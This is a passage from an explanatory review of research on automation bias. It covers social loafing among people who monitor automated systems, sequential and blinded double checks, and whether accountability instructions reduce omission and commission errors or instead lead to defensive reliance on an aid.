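The partners also duplicated much of their work. Together they made about 169 full checks but covered only 125 trials, so they checked about 44 trials twice. If they had taken alternate trials, the pair would have covered all 144 with 72 checks each, fewer than they made. They could not arrange this because they were not allowed to talk. A real crew could quickly agree to divide the work, but then each trial would get only one check, and nobody would catch a partner's lapse. The result is therefore weak evidence about crews who can coordinate, and better evidence about people who separately make the same check.

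The partners do not seem to have skipped the same trials. If two people each check 84.56 trials at random, they should cover about 119 between them. The real pairs covered slightly more, though this may be luck because there were so few pairs. In this task, where the trials looked much alike, the shortfall came from people checking less rather than from both partners overlooking the same difficult cases. On a flight deck, where some events are much harder to notice than others, crew members could both check less and miss the same difficult events.

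The gap grew during the session. People working alone gradually checked slightly more, perhaps because they became quicker at it, while people with a partner checked slightly less. Together, pairs checked clearly more than individuals for about the first eight minutes, but then lost most of this advantage. A short trial could therefore make a double-checking procedure look more effective than it will be after an hour.

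In questionnaires afterwards, people with a partner agreed much less that they had been solely responsible for the monitoring. But they did not report feeling significantly less motivated or liable, or rate their own performance lower. Either they did not realize they had reduced their effort or they did not want to admit it. Staff may therefore wrongly tell a manager that they don't rely on each other's checks.

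"Loafing" may also be an unfair word for what the participants did. They had two other tasks for which nobody else was responsible, so it made sense to move some attention to those and let the partner share the monitoring. Cymek and colleagues recorded performance on the other tasks but did not report it, so it is not clear whether people worked less or shifted their effort to those tasks. The effect on monitoring is the same either way, but the remedy differs. Someone who is overloaded needs less to do, and feedback on monitoring may just make them neglect the coolant task.

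The automated system never made a mistake in this experiment, so the results show how often people checked it but not how often they would have missed a failure. People sometimes open a reading without taking it in, so they can check the system and still miss a failure.

### Individual feedback

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured both checks and missed failures in two experiments. Some participants monitored an automated system alone. Others had a partner and were told that only the team's performance would count. A third group had a partner but expected individual feedback after the experiment. Participants who had a partner and expected no individual feedback made significantly fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than those working alone. Even with the two partners' results combined, the team did no better than one person.

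Two people monitoring together may do no better than one if each finds 25% fewer failures than they would alone, even if neither is especially careless. If people alone find 90% of failures, partners with this loss will find 67.5% each and about 89% together, so the second person adds nothing. If people alone find only 60%, partners will find 45% each and about 70% together, which is a useful gain. Loafing is therefore most likely to cancel the benefit of a second person where lone monitors are already very good. This may be true of safety-critical workplaces, which choose and train careful people.

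Team members who expected individual feedback checked about as often as people working alone and found about as many failures, and their teams did better than a single person. Each member's check was still partly dispensable because they had a partner, but the experimenters could now identify each person's work. This suggests that being identifiable matters more than being indispensable, at least in a short session with a stranger.

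No group in the comparison both worked alone and expected feedback, so it is unclear whether the promise of feedback counteracted loafing or simply makes everybody more careful. If it makes everybody more careful, an employer could get some of the benefit by giving feedback to the person who already does the job, without adding a second person.

The experiments also tested only the expectation of feedback, since the feedback itself came after the monitoring had ended. At work, people would soon learn whether anyone looked at their records, and if nobody did, the promise of feedback would probably lose its effect. Real failures are also so rare that a record of failures caught would be almost empty. A record of checks made, like the log in the Berlin simulations, would fill up much faster, but it would reward people for opening readings even if they didn't take them in.

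### Checking one after the other

In many workplaces, the person doing the second check receives the first person's results. Watson and Sides write in *Check Mate* that high-hazard industries trust two-person and independent checks despite a lack of evidence for them.

The second inspector's job is especially discouraging because the better the first inspector is, the less the second one's effort achieves, and the second can see this from the results. Suppose that 5% of products are defective. If the first inspector catches 80% of the defects, the second will have one left to find in every 100 products. If the first catches 99%, the second will have one in every 2,000.

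In 2022, Cymek and Manzey tested people who checked the quality of chemical products one after another. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a later study from the same university, reports that when people in the second position saw that the first person made almost no errors, they checked less and less often. As a result, they missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone.

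A blinded check hides the first person's results until the second person has finished. Bertović describes a German nuclear standard that requires something similar for manual ultrasonic tests of important reactor components. One inspector works for the plant's owner and another for the authorities, and they compare results only afterwards. Blinding keeps the second inspector from seeing steady evidence that the first makes no mistakes, and from simply agreeing with what is already on the form.

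But blinded inspectors still know that someone else is checking. The partners in the 2016 experiment could not see each other's results, and they still made about a quarter fewer checks than people working alone, so blinding by itself is unlikely to restore full effort. Blinding also produces two separate records, so a supervisor can see who missed what and give each person feedback. When the second inspector only adds corrections to the first one's report, a report without corrections could mean that the second inspector found nothing wrong or did not look.

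Bertović describes a 1997 experiment in which Conte and Jacobs found similar effects outside automation monitoring. They asked students to find 12 errors in a transcript-checking task. Some students worked alone, while others believed that a fellow student, a faculty member or a computer had already checked the work or would check it later. Students made fewer errors when they worked alone than when they believed there was another checker. They loafed less when their own contribution was identifiable and more when they thought the other checker was highly reliable. A trusted colleague and a trusted computer may therefore reduce effort in much the same way, so adding a colleague may not correct for over-reliance on the computer.

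Bertović's own two experiments did not find the expected loafing. They simulated the inspection of copper canisters for spent nuclear fuel, in which inspectors search ultrasonic images for signs of defects. The first experiment examined the person who checks first. Its 29 participants, mostly trainee inspectors, searched 20 images containing 37 such signs, once believing that they were working alone and once believing that a partner would repeat the task after them. Their performance did not differ between the two conditions, and on average they missed only one of the 37 signs in each.

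In the second experiment, 55 people checked a report that was supposedly written by another inspector and contained planted errors. Bertović expected people who were told that this inspector was highly experienced to be less careful, but they performed better. This is the opposite of what Marold's results would suggest.

These experiments differ from the Berlin control-room studies in ways that could explain the results. The participants had only one task, so nothing else competed for their attention. In the first experiment, they also found so many of the signs that a modest drop in effort might not have shown up in the score. Many of them were training for this kind of work and may have cared more about doing it well. Still, the results count against the idea that people always check less when someone else is checking too. Loafing seems more likely when someone is busy with other work,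 though no experiment described here varied the workload to test this.

### A robot as the first inspector

An automated aid can be the first checker in a double check. In *Lean back or lean in?*, participants searched images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half worked alone. The others received boards that an industrial robot called Panda had supposedly inspected, with red marks around the defects it had found. In fact, the experimenters had prepared the marks in advance. The marks were correct in the first three blocks of 80 images, but in the fourth block, five of the 24 defects had no mark.

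The analysis covered 42 students. Of the five unmarked defects, students working alone found an average of 4.2 and those working with the robot found 3.3. Students working with the robot therefore missed about 1.7 defects, more than twice the 0.8 missed by those working alone.

Participants working with the robot did not seem to search less. The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, which let the computer record how much of each board they uncovered. Both groups uncovered around 90% of the image area on average and spent similar amounts of time on it. Both also agreed that they had made a great effort and felt responsible for the task. The paper suggests that participants working with the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed, which resembles the "looking but not seeing" in the space capsule experiment. If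 this is right, some loafing will not show up in a log of completed checks.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The published *p*-value of .029 makes sense only for a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about .07. The statistical tests of search area and search time also excluded the fourth block, which contained the unmarked defects. They show that the groups searched similarly while the robot performed perfectly, but not whether this continued once it began to miss defects.

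Explanations other than social loafing are also possible. The marks may have drawn people's eyes away from the rest of the board, as the prompts on mammograms may do. People may also have learned over 240 images that unmarked boards were fine, without thinking of the robot as a teammate. That would make the result an ordinary omission error, like those of students with the W/PANES aid. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing everyone the same marks but telling some people that a human colleague had made them. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, use the term "algorithmic loafing" for following a machine's recommendations without analyzing them, but that behavior overlaps so much with automation bias that the new term does not help identify the cause.

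In an earlier experiment, in 2020, Onnasch and Panayotidis had people fill gift bags with cotton balls, alone or with a human or robot partner. People filled about as many bags and made about as many mistakes in each case, although those with the robot tended to report the least effort. Filling bags produces a visible result, whereas someone looking at a circuit board can appear to be concentrating without paying attention.

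The effect could be larger in a factory. Linda Onnasch, one of the researchers on the circuit-board study, told Robohub that motivation tends to fall much more in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback than it did in their 90-minute session. People also tend to loaf less in a laboratory because they know someone is observing them. But the students had little reason to care about the circuit boards, and the Collective Effort Model predicts more effort from an inspector who knows that a missed crack could injure someone.

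The robot improved detection even though the people working with it were less attentive. People working alone found about 80% of the defects. The robot marked 91 of the 96, and the people working with it found another 3.3 on average, so together they caught about 98% if the people left the correct marks in place. Had they been as attentive as people working alone, the total would have been about 99%. Because they were less attentive, they missed roughly one extra defect in the last 80 images.

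## Does telling people they are accountable reduce these errors?

Telling people that they will have to justify their work reduces these errors in some experiments and makes no detectable difference in others. The best evidence of a benefit comes from an experiment published in 2000, in which participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable for their speed or steering. Similar instructions did not significantly help airline pilots in a 1998 study or users of hiring software in a 2023 study. Those two studies were small, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected.

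### Pilots who felt accountable

The idea that accountability might help came from research on judgment. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) describes a 1980s study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people held accountable for their judgments gave less weight to the first information they received. On a flight deck, the aid's message is often the first information about a problem, so pilots who expect to explain themselves might accept it less readily. But watching instruments while flying is different from forming an opinion, and Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) noted in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* that nobody had yet established how far the benefits of accountability extended to monitoring tasks of this kind.

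Mosier and colleagues tested this in their 1998 study of airline pilots, who flew simulated flights alone. Instructions meant to make some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation cross-checked it more and made fewer errors.

This comparison does not show that feeling accountable made pilots verify more, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and verify more. Suppose half of a group of pilots are careful and verify 80% of the aid's messages, while the other half verify 40%. If 80% of the careful pilots and 40% of the others say they feel accountable, the pilots who say so will verify 67% of messages on average and the rest will verify 50%, even if feeling accountable has no effect on how much anyone verifies.

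Pilots may also judge how accountable they felt by how the flight went, claiming responsibility if they checked everything and caught the errors, and blaming the computer if they shut down a healthy engine. The comparison was post hoc (not planned in advance), and researchers who try several ways of dividing their participants will sometimes find a significant difference by chance.

The instructions avoid these problems because the experimenters decided who received them. But their failure to reduce errors does not prove that accountability is useless, since they may have had little or no effect on how accountable the pilots felt. This is likely with airline pilots, because their profession already holds them responsible for the flight. If feeling accountable prevented two errors in every six, but the instructions produced that feeling in only an extra 15% of pilots, the groups would differ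 by an average of only 0.3 errors, which a simulator study would almost certainly miss.

Two conference papers from 1996 give a more favorable impression of accountability. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) presents accountability as a remedy, but the result in its abstract concerns people who perceived themselves as accountable. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same kind of result from parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. Both papers therefore share the weakness of the 1998 comparison. They also provide only weak independent confirmation, because the same research group wrote all three and probably reported some of the same participants more than once.

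### Accountable for what?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 2000 experiment gives better evidence because the instructions themselves made a difference. It divided 181 participants, none of them pilots, into five groups. One group was not accountable. The other four expected to have to justify their overall performance, accuracy, speed or tracking (how well they steered), depending on the group, in an interview afterwards.

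Participants who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors than the non-accountable group, and they cross-checked the aid more. Participants who were accountable for speed or tracking did not make fewer errors than the non-accountable group, and they checked the aid less.

This may be because obeying the aid without checking it leaves people more time or attention for the task they will have to justify their performance on. Reading a gauge before obeying a directive takes time, so people who will have to justify slow responses have a reason to skip it. Tracking is continuous and happens on a different part of the screen, so people who will have to justify poor steering have a reason to keep looking there. A hospital that held radiologists accountable only for how many scans they read per hour could therefore get less checking than one that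 didn't hold them accountable at all.

Accountability seems to have moved participants' effort toward whatever they expected to explain. If it had made them try harder at everything, the speed and tracking groups should have checked at least as much as the non-accountable group, but they checked less.

The benefit was probably not trivial. In a direct comparison of two groups of about 36 people, the averages have to differ by almost half a standard deviation to be significant at the 5% level. If commission errors varied as much as they did in the W/PANES crew experiment, that is about 0.9 errors out of six. The true benefit may be smaller than the measured one, because experiments of this size tend to reach significance when chance has exaggerated the effect.

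The result may also depend on how accountable the comparison group felt. *Check the box!*, the 2023 study of personnel selection, reports that Skitka's group found it hard to vary responsibility in a laboratory because participants expect the experimenters to evaluate them anyway. If the comparison group felt somewhat accountable, the experiment measured the effect of adding more accountability, not the full effect of having any. People at work may expect less scrutiny than laboratory volunteers, in which case an interview could make more difference to them.

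### Accountability or a clear goal?

Parasuraman and Manzey objected in a 2010 review that the instructions set specific goals as well as making people accountable. Someone told that she will have to justify her accuracy also learns that the experimenters care about accuracy, and she might try harder to be accurate even if she expected no interview. The non-accountable group received no such goal, so comparing the groups cannot separate the effect of accountability from the effect of the goal.

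The objection is a good one, because goals alone could explain most of the results. People with a speed goal would hurry and people with a tracking goal would concentrate on steering, whether or not anybody questioned them later. Goals explain the overall-performance group less easily, since "overall performance" is hardly a specific goal, but the phrase may still have reminded people that the gauges and waypoints counted as well as the steering.

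The crew experiment provides some evidence that a clear goal alone does not reduce errors. Students who were told that they must check every directive had a very clear goal and no interview to prepare for, but they did not make significantly fewer errors. However, the groups were small, and the instruction specified which action to take rather than which result mattered.

An experiment could separate accountability from goals by varying them independently:

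| | No interview expected | Interview expected |
|---|---|---|
| No particular goal | Neither | Accountability only |
| Told that accuracy matters most | Goal only | Goal and accountability |

If goals explain the whole benefit, both groups given a goal (bottom row) will make fewer errors than the group with neither, and the interview will add nothing. If accountability alone is enough, both groups told to expect an interview (right-hand column) will improve. Or only the group with both may improve, perhaps because people work harder when they are accountable but need a goal to know what to work on.

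The instructions would have to mention the interview without hinting at what it will cover. People who expect no interview must also believe that nobody will examine their results, or the groups will differ less than intended. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one commission error in six between any two groups, the study would need about 56 people per group. The total of 224 is not many more than Skitka, Mosier and Burdick recruited.

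The experiment should also count how often people reject correct directives and how long they take to follow them, because expecting an interview could make people anxious enough to reject good advice too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper about how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, counts reliance as appropriate only if people can tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

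The answer matters in practice because interviewing staff takes more effort than setting them a goal. If a clear goal is enough, a manager can tell staff that catching the aid's mistakes matters more than speed, without having to question them afterwards.

### Combat identification

Later researchers tried accountability with other tasks. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 undergraduates do a simulated combat identification task, in which mistakes could mean firing on one's own side or failing to identify an enemy. The aid was 60% reliable for some students and 80% reliable for others, and some students in each group were accountable. Overall, students with the 60% aid made more identification errors than those with the 80% aid, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

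Shah and Bliss conclude that greater accountability may reduce the harm from an unreliable aid. Accountable students may well have checked the advice and caught more of its mistakes. But if they had stopped using the aid, they would also have done equally well whether it was right 60% or 80% of the time.

Suppose the students could identify 75% of targets correctly by themselves. If accountability led them to ignore the aid instead of always obeying it, accuracy would rise from 60% to 75% in the group with the 60% aid and fall from 80% to 75% in the group with the 80% aid. An employer would therefore benefit only if the aid was less accurate than the people using it.

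The experiment was also small. If the students were spread evenly, there were 13 in each combination of aid and accountability. With two groups that size, a difference must be about 1.1 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected, which is very large for the effect of an instruction. The result supports a benefit from accountability but gives little information about its size.

### Sharing resources with a computer

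León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, used 40 participants to study a different relationship, in which a person and a computer work as partners and the computer does not give advice. Wilkins's thesis describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

Each participant ran a simulated hospital for 16 minutes while a computer ran another. Each patient needed a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon, and each patient treated was worth a point. Either hospital could lend staff to the other. The two hospitals were busy at different times, and the computer lent staff about as generously as the participant did.

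Half of the participants read in one extra line of the training slides that an expert would interview them afterwards about their strategies. The others heard that a broken hard drive kept the researchers from collecting data, and an unplugged drive lay next to the computer to make this believable. The researcher also posed as an assistant who knew little about the study, because Wilkins wanted to know whether accountability would work without an authority figure in the room.

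| Average per participant | Interview expected | Told that no data was being collected |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the computer | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Patients treated in the computer's hospital | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated in the participant's hospital | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated in both | 137.55 | 135.8 |

Participants who expected an interview lent about 50% more staff. This helped the computer's hospital and slightly harmed their own, and both differences were statistically significant. The combined score rose by 1.75 patients, which was not significant (95% confidence interval roughly −2 to +5).

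The experiment shows that a single line about an interview can change how people work with a computer, but not that accountability reduces automation bias, because the computer never gave wrong advice and the participants had nothing to verify. Participants may also have lent more staff because helping the other hospital would be easy to defend in an interview, whatever its effect on the total.

Besides the difference in interviews, one group believed that nobody was recording its performance, which could reduce effort by itself. A workplace that already keeps records would therefore probably see a smaller change if it added interviews.

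Wilkins tried to measure accountability by asking participants how prepared they were to justify their decisions. The group that expected an interview rated itself slightly lower (5.55 out of 7, compared with 5.95), but the difference was not significant. The question may have measured confidence instead of accountability, since people who expect to face an expert have more reason to worry about being unprepared. Participants' ratings of their effort and mental workload did not differ significantly between the groups either.

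### Choosing job applicants with an AI dashboard

The test closest to current uses of AI is *Check the box!*, by Cordula Kupfer and colleagues at the University of Graz. Its 93 participants, nearly all students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, a dashboard rated ten applicants, and each participant had up to ten minutes to choose the best five.

The researchers planted three mistakes in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognize an academic title. The opening screen gave no sign of these mistakes, so participants could discover them only by clicking through to an applicant's pages.

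One group received basic instructions. A second also heard that similar systems make mistakes and that checking all the relevant information was essential. The third, the responsibility group, heard that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions, that participants had to verify the dashboard's ratings, and that they were responsible for the choice. This group was also told to expect questions about the reasons for its decisions. *Check the box!* distinguishes responsibility, the duty to do a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain it. The experiment tests both because the responsibility group expected to explain its choices.

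| | Basic instructions | Warning about mistakes | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.32 | 15.18 | 10.47 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.43 | 14.76 | 9.91 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The responsibility group did not check significantly more than the group with basic instructions or choose better applicants. Its members did agree more strongly that they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible (an average of 3.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). People can therefore report checking out of a sense of responsibility even when they don't measurably check more than others. This is another reason for caution about the pilots who reported feeling accountable, although those pilots did perform better.

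The warning had more effect on checking. For the first job, the warned group opened almost twice as many detail pages as the group with basic instructions, a significant difference. For the second job, its only significant increases were in the use of transcripts of each applicant's conversation with a chatbot. The transcripts did not show the planted mistakes, which may be one reason the extra reading did not lead to better choices. All three groups also averaged more than four correct choices out of five, so they had little room to improve.

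These results do not show that a warning works better than responsibility. For the first job, the warned group opened 4.7 more detail pages than the responsibility group, but this difference is not significant, based on the published averages and standard deviations. The results also do not rule out a worthwhile effect of responsibility. The 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from 3.9 fewer detail pages to 8.2 more, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the measured effect of the warning.

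*Check the box!* offers two explanations for the lack of an effect. Participants may have felt accountable for the result of their decision rather than for how they reached it, or participants in all three groups may already have expected the researchers to evaluate them. The format may also have mattered, because participants promised "questions about the reasoning" could have expected a form to fill in, which is less intimidating than an interview with an expert.

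### How large is the effect?

Chance could explain much of the disagreement among these results. Suppose accountability reduced errors by 0.4 standard deviations in every task. In the W/PANES crew experiment, this would have been about 0.75 fewer commission errors out of six, a worthwhile improvement. But a study comparing two groups of 30 people would find a significant difference only about one time in three. Several such studies would therefore produce mixed results even if accountability worked equally well in all of them.

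*Check the box!* had too few participants to reliably detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations in a comparison between two of its groups. An 80% chance of detecting that effect takes about 98 people in each group, and its groups had between 28 and 33. The paper states that its 90 participants were enough, so its failure to find an effect is weaker evidence than it implies.

Researchers are more likely to publish and cite an experiment that finds an effect, so the true average effect is probably smaller than the published successes suggest. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* also notes that relatively few new studies examine ways to reduce automation bias, and that earlier attempts had limited or mixed success.

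Making people accountable for accuracy or overall performance could plausibly reduce these errors by a moderate amount if people have the time and information to check. This is uncertain because most of the support comes from one fairly large experiment, and goals may explain some of its result. There is no good reason to expect the same effect size in every task. The 2000 experiment found opposite effects on checking even within a single task, depending on what people had to justify.

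Explaining omission and commission errors to people has about as much support as making them accountable, but in the crew experiment it reduced only commission errors. Accountability reduced both kinds in the 2000 experiment, which would be a real advantage if other researchers could repeat the result. An interview may give people a reason to keep checking even when nothing on the screen prompts them to.

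It is also unclear how long any benefit lasts. Wilkins notes that most accountability experiments appear to be short. Participants in *Check the box!* never had to answer the questions they were told to expect. This does no harm in a single session, but it would probably not work for long with employees.

The effect may also differ between students and professionals. An interview can add a good deal of pressure for a student who has little at stake in a laboratory, but one more instruction may add very little for a professional who already expects to answer for serious mistakes. That would fit the failure of the instructions in the 1998 study of pilots.

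Professionals are still prone to automation bias, however. BrainFacts describes a study in which very experienced radiologists' accuracy at detecting cancer fell from nearly 80% to 45% when an AI system gave an incorrect result. For less experienced radiologists, it fell from around 80% to about 22%. Radiologists may expect to answer for a missed cancer but not to be asked on an ordinary day whether they checked the AI system's output. If so, they would learn nothing new from a general reminder of their responsibility, but regular questions about how they checked particular cases might still change what they do.

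## When does accountability fail or make people follow the aid more?

Accountability tends to fail when people learn too late that they will be held accountable, or when they answer to someone who can't tell a careful decision from a careless one. It may also make people follow an aid more if they expect their manager to trust the aid and to excuse agreement with it more readily than disagreement. The most direct evidence for this comes from an experiment on valuing a house, so it is unclear how common the problem is in control rooms or hospitals. Accountability can also have the opposite effect, because people under pressure to be right sometimes reject good advice.

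### Conditions for a benefit

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces, worsens or has no effect on biases in judgment. They concluded that it encourages self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know their audience's views. The audience must be well informed and care about both accuracy and how people reach their decisions. Tetlock later told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that people must also respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. It is still uncertain how far these conditions apply to monitoring an automated aid.

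Timing matters because people who learn they are accountable only after acting can no longer choose differently. They usually look for reasons why they were right, which Tetlock calls "post-decisional bolstering". A pilot who first hears about an interview after shutting down an engine has a motive to remember the evidence for a fire and forget the normal temperature reading. An investigation after an accident therefore cannot improve the decision it examines, although it may make other pilots expect questions about their own decisions in future.

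Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger's 1989 experiment, *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, tested how people respond when they know the opinion of the audience they answer to. In the model behind it, people who know the audience's views save effort by moving toward them, while people who don't know them try to anticipate objections. Staff who work with an automated aid usually know that their managers approve of it, since the managers bought it, so the easiest way to satisfy them is to agree with the aid.

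In the W/PANES experiments, conformity would have had the opposite effect. Participants knew that the experimenters trusted the gauges over the aid, so those who wanted to please the experimenters had a reason to check the gauges. This may partly explain why accountability for accuracy worked in the 2000 experiment. If a hospital had just announced that its new AI system outperforms radiologists, the same promise of an interview could lead radiologists to check the system less.

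The audience must also be able to recognize a good decision. A reviewer who sees only the aid's recommendation and the operator's response cannot tell whether an operator who agreed with the aid checked the instruments first. People may also tell an audience what it wants to hear. In *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 study by Brown, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

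### Justifying the process or answering for the result

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) distinguishes process accountability, where people must justify only how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, where they answer only for the result. A pilot who shut down a healthy engine after reading every instrument would do well under the first and badly under the second.

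Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared process and outcome accountability in 1996 by asking people to judge other people's attitudes. Process accountability made participants use more of the available information and improved their calibration, so events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. Outcome accountability made judgments vary more in ways unrelated to the right answer. The researchers compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure without explaining how to do it.

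However, the comparison was not entirely fair. According to Patil and colleagues' survey of the methods, participants under process accountability expected an interview, while those under outcome accountability had a chance of a cash bonus and no conversation with anyone. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from expecting an interview, which may have made participants feel that the researchers took them seriously.

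The advantage of process accountability also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability when people could weigh each cue separately, but not when they had to read the cues as a pattern. Comparing one W/PANES directive with one gauge is the simpler kind of task. Diagnosing an engine from several instruments at once is closer to reading a pattern, so having to explain each step may help less there.

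Process accountability can also lead to conformity. Laboratory participants usually don't know what their interviewers regard as a good procedure, so they have to think about what they could defend. Employees often have the organization's preferred procedure in writing, and Patil and colleagues warn that they may follow it even if it is defective. If that procedure is to consult the aid and act on its recommendation, an employee can comply fully while following wrong advice.

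### A ten-month test

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, found the opposite ranking in a forecasting tournament. Over ten months, 1,850 participants estimated probabilities for 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All had the same forecasting training. The researchers randomly assigned them to be accountable for their accuracy, their process or an equal mix of both.

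Half of the process score came from measures of activity, such as how often participants updated their forecasts and how many links they included in their explanations. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of those explanations. The Brier score measures accuracy by adding up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, and runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones. The last column shows the probability a forecaster would have to give the correct answer on every two-option question to get each Brier score.

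| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Equivalent probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 63% |
| Outcome and process | 0.30 | 61% |
| Process | 0.33 | 59% |
| Nothing | 0.41 | 55% |

The outcome group's lead over the process group was statistically significant and grew during the season. Among individual forecasters, the lead was smaller, at about 0.02, and appeared only on the later questions. The process group's one advantage was that its explanations were more persuasive, leading readers to change a forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group.

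The figure for people who were accountable for nothing deserves less weight. They joined through a separate recruitment drive and received no training or feedback, and the paper warns that they were poorly matched with the others. Training probably does not explain the gap, because untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes scored 0.27, but the lack of feedback could explain some of it.

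Siegel-Jacobs and Yates tested people in a single session, while the forecasters had months to learn what worked. The process group also had a reason to raise its activity score, and adding links to an explanation does not improve the forecast.

Most people who monitor an aid would have much less to learn from. If an aid is right 99% of the time, there is a 37% chance that it never fails in 100 decisions. An operator who always obeys it would then get the same results as one who checks every recommendation, so nobody could tell them apart by outcomes until the aid failed. When failures are rare, it is therefore more promising to hold operators accountable for how they decided, provided that they are asked what the instruments showed and not only whether they followed the procedure.

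Chang and colleagues also cite a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka's group as evidence that outcome accountability makes pilots better at improvising than process accountability does. This appears to be a mistake, because the group's 1999 experiment did not vary accountability.

### Defensive reliance

Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with equally skilled intelligence analysts looking for countries that are secretly building nuclear weapons. An analyst who fears blame for missing a weapons program will raise more false alarms, while one who fears blame for false alarms will miss more programs.

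The same reasoning applies to automated aids. Defensive reliance is following an aid because agreeing with it is easier to justify than overriding it. It differs from diffusion of responsibility, which *Check the box!* describes as people unconsciously handing their responsibility to a co-worker or a system. Someone who relies defensively may follow the aid because they feel entirely responsible.

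*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) reports an experiment whose payoffs can serve as a realistic example. Students played quality inspectors in a factory where 40% of items were defective, and an alert system advised them on each item. A correct decision earned 1 point, discarding an intact item lost 1 and passing a defective item lost 2. Students therefore scored 3 points less for passing a defective item than for the correct decision, and 2 points less for discarding an intact one.

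Suppose the aid classifies an item as intact, but the inspector suspects a defect and has a manager who trusts the aid. If the inspector passes the item and it proves defective, the manager mostly blames the aid, and the inspector receives only a quarter of the usual penalty. If the inspector discards the item and it proves intact, the inspector takes all the blame.

| Mistake | Cost to the factory | Penalty for the inspector |
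|---|---|---|
| Follows the aid and passes a defective item | 3 | 0.75 |
| Overrides the aid and discards an intact item | 2 | 2 |

Let *w* be the inspector's estimate of the probability that the aid is wrong, *F* the penalty for following wrong advice and *O* the penalty for overriding right advice. The expected penalty is *wF* for following the aid and (1 − *w*)*O* for overriding it. A self-protective inspector follows the aid whenever *wF* < (1 − *w*)*O*, or equivalently *w* < *O*/(*F* + *O*).

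With the factory's costs, this limit is 2/5, so the inspector should override the aid once the chance of a defect exceeds 40%. With the inspector's own penalties, the limit is 2/2.75, or about 73%. Between 50% and 73%, the inspector follows the aid despite believing it is probably wrong. At 60%, for example, following the aid costs the factory 1.8 points on average and overriding it costs 0.8, but the inspector's expected penalties are 0.45 for following and 0.8 for overriding.

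The limit is above 50% only if *O* is larger than *F*. Self-protection therefore leads people to follow advice they believe is wrong only when they would be blamed more for an unnecessary override than for a mistake shared with the aid. Rewarding correct overrides has the same effect as raising *F*. In this example, the factory could restore the 40% limit by giving inspectors 2.25 points for each defective item they catch after the aid has passed it.

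The penalties also affect whether the inspector looks at the evidence. Of the items that the more accurate of Douer and Meyer's two alert systems passed, about 9% were defective. To raise the probability of a defect from 9% to 40%, the inspector needs evidence that is about 7 times as likely to come from a defective item as from an intact one, and to raise it to 73%, about 27 times as likely. If the instruments rarely give evidence that strong, the inspector gains little by looking. Defensive reliance could then produce the same behavior as inattention, and a manager could not tell from a log of skipped checks which was the cause.

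### Do people who must justify themselves rely more on algorithms?

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) provide a partial test in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. Their 410 online participants estimated the value of a house that they imagined owning. Some were deciding whether to sell it, while others had to report its value on a loan application that a lender would review. They then received a second estimate, always 6% below their first, from either an algorithm or a real estate agent, and gave a final figure.

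The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice as a weight from 0, if they kept their own figure, to 1, if they adopted the adviser's. Some participants also learned that 90% of the adviser's estimates were accurate.

| Average weight on the algorithm's estimate | Deciding whether to sell | Reporting to a lender |
|---|---|---|
| No accuracy rate given | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 90% accuracy rate given | 0.65 | 0.70 |

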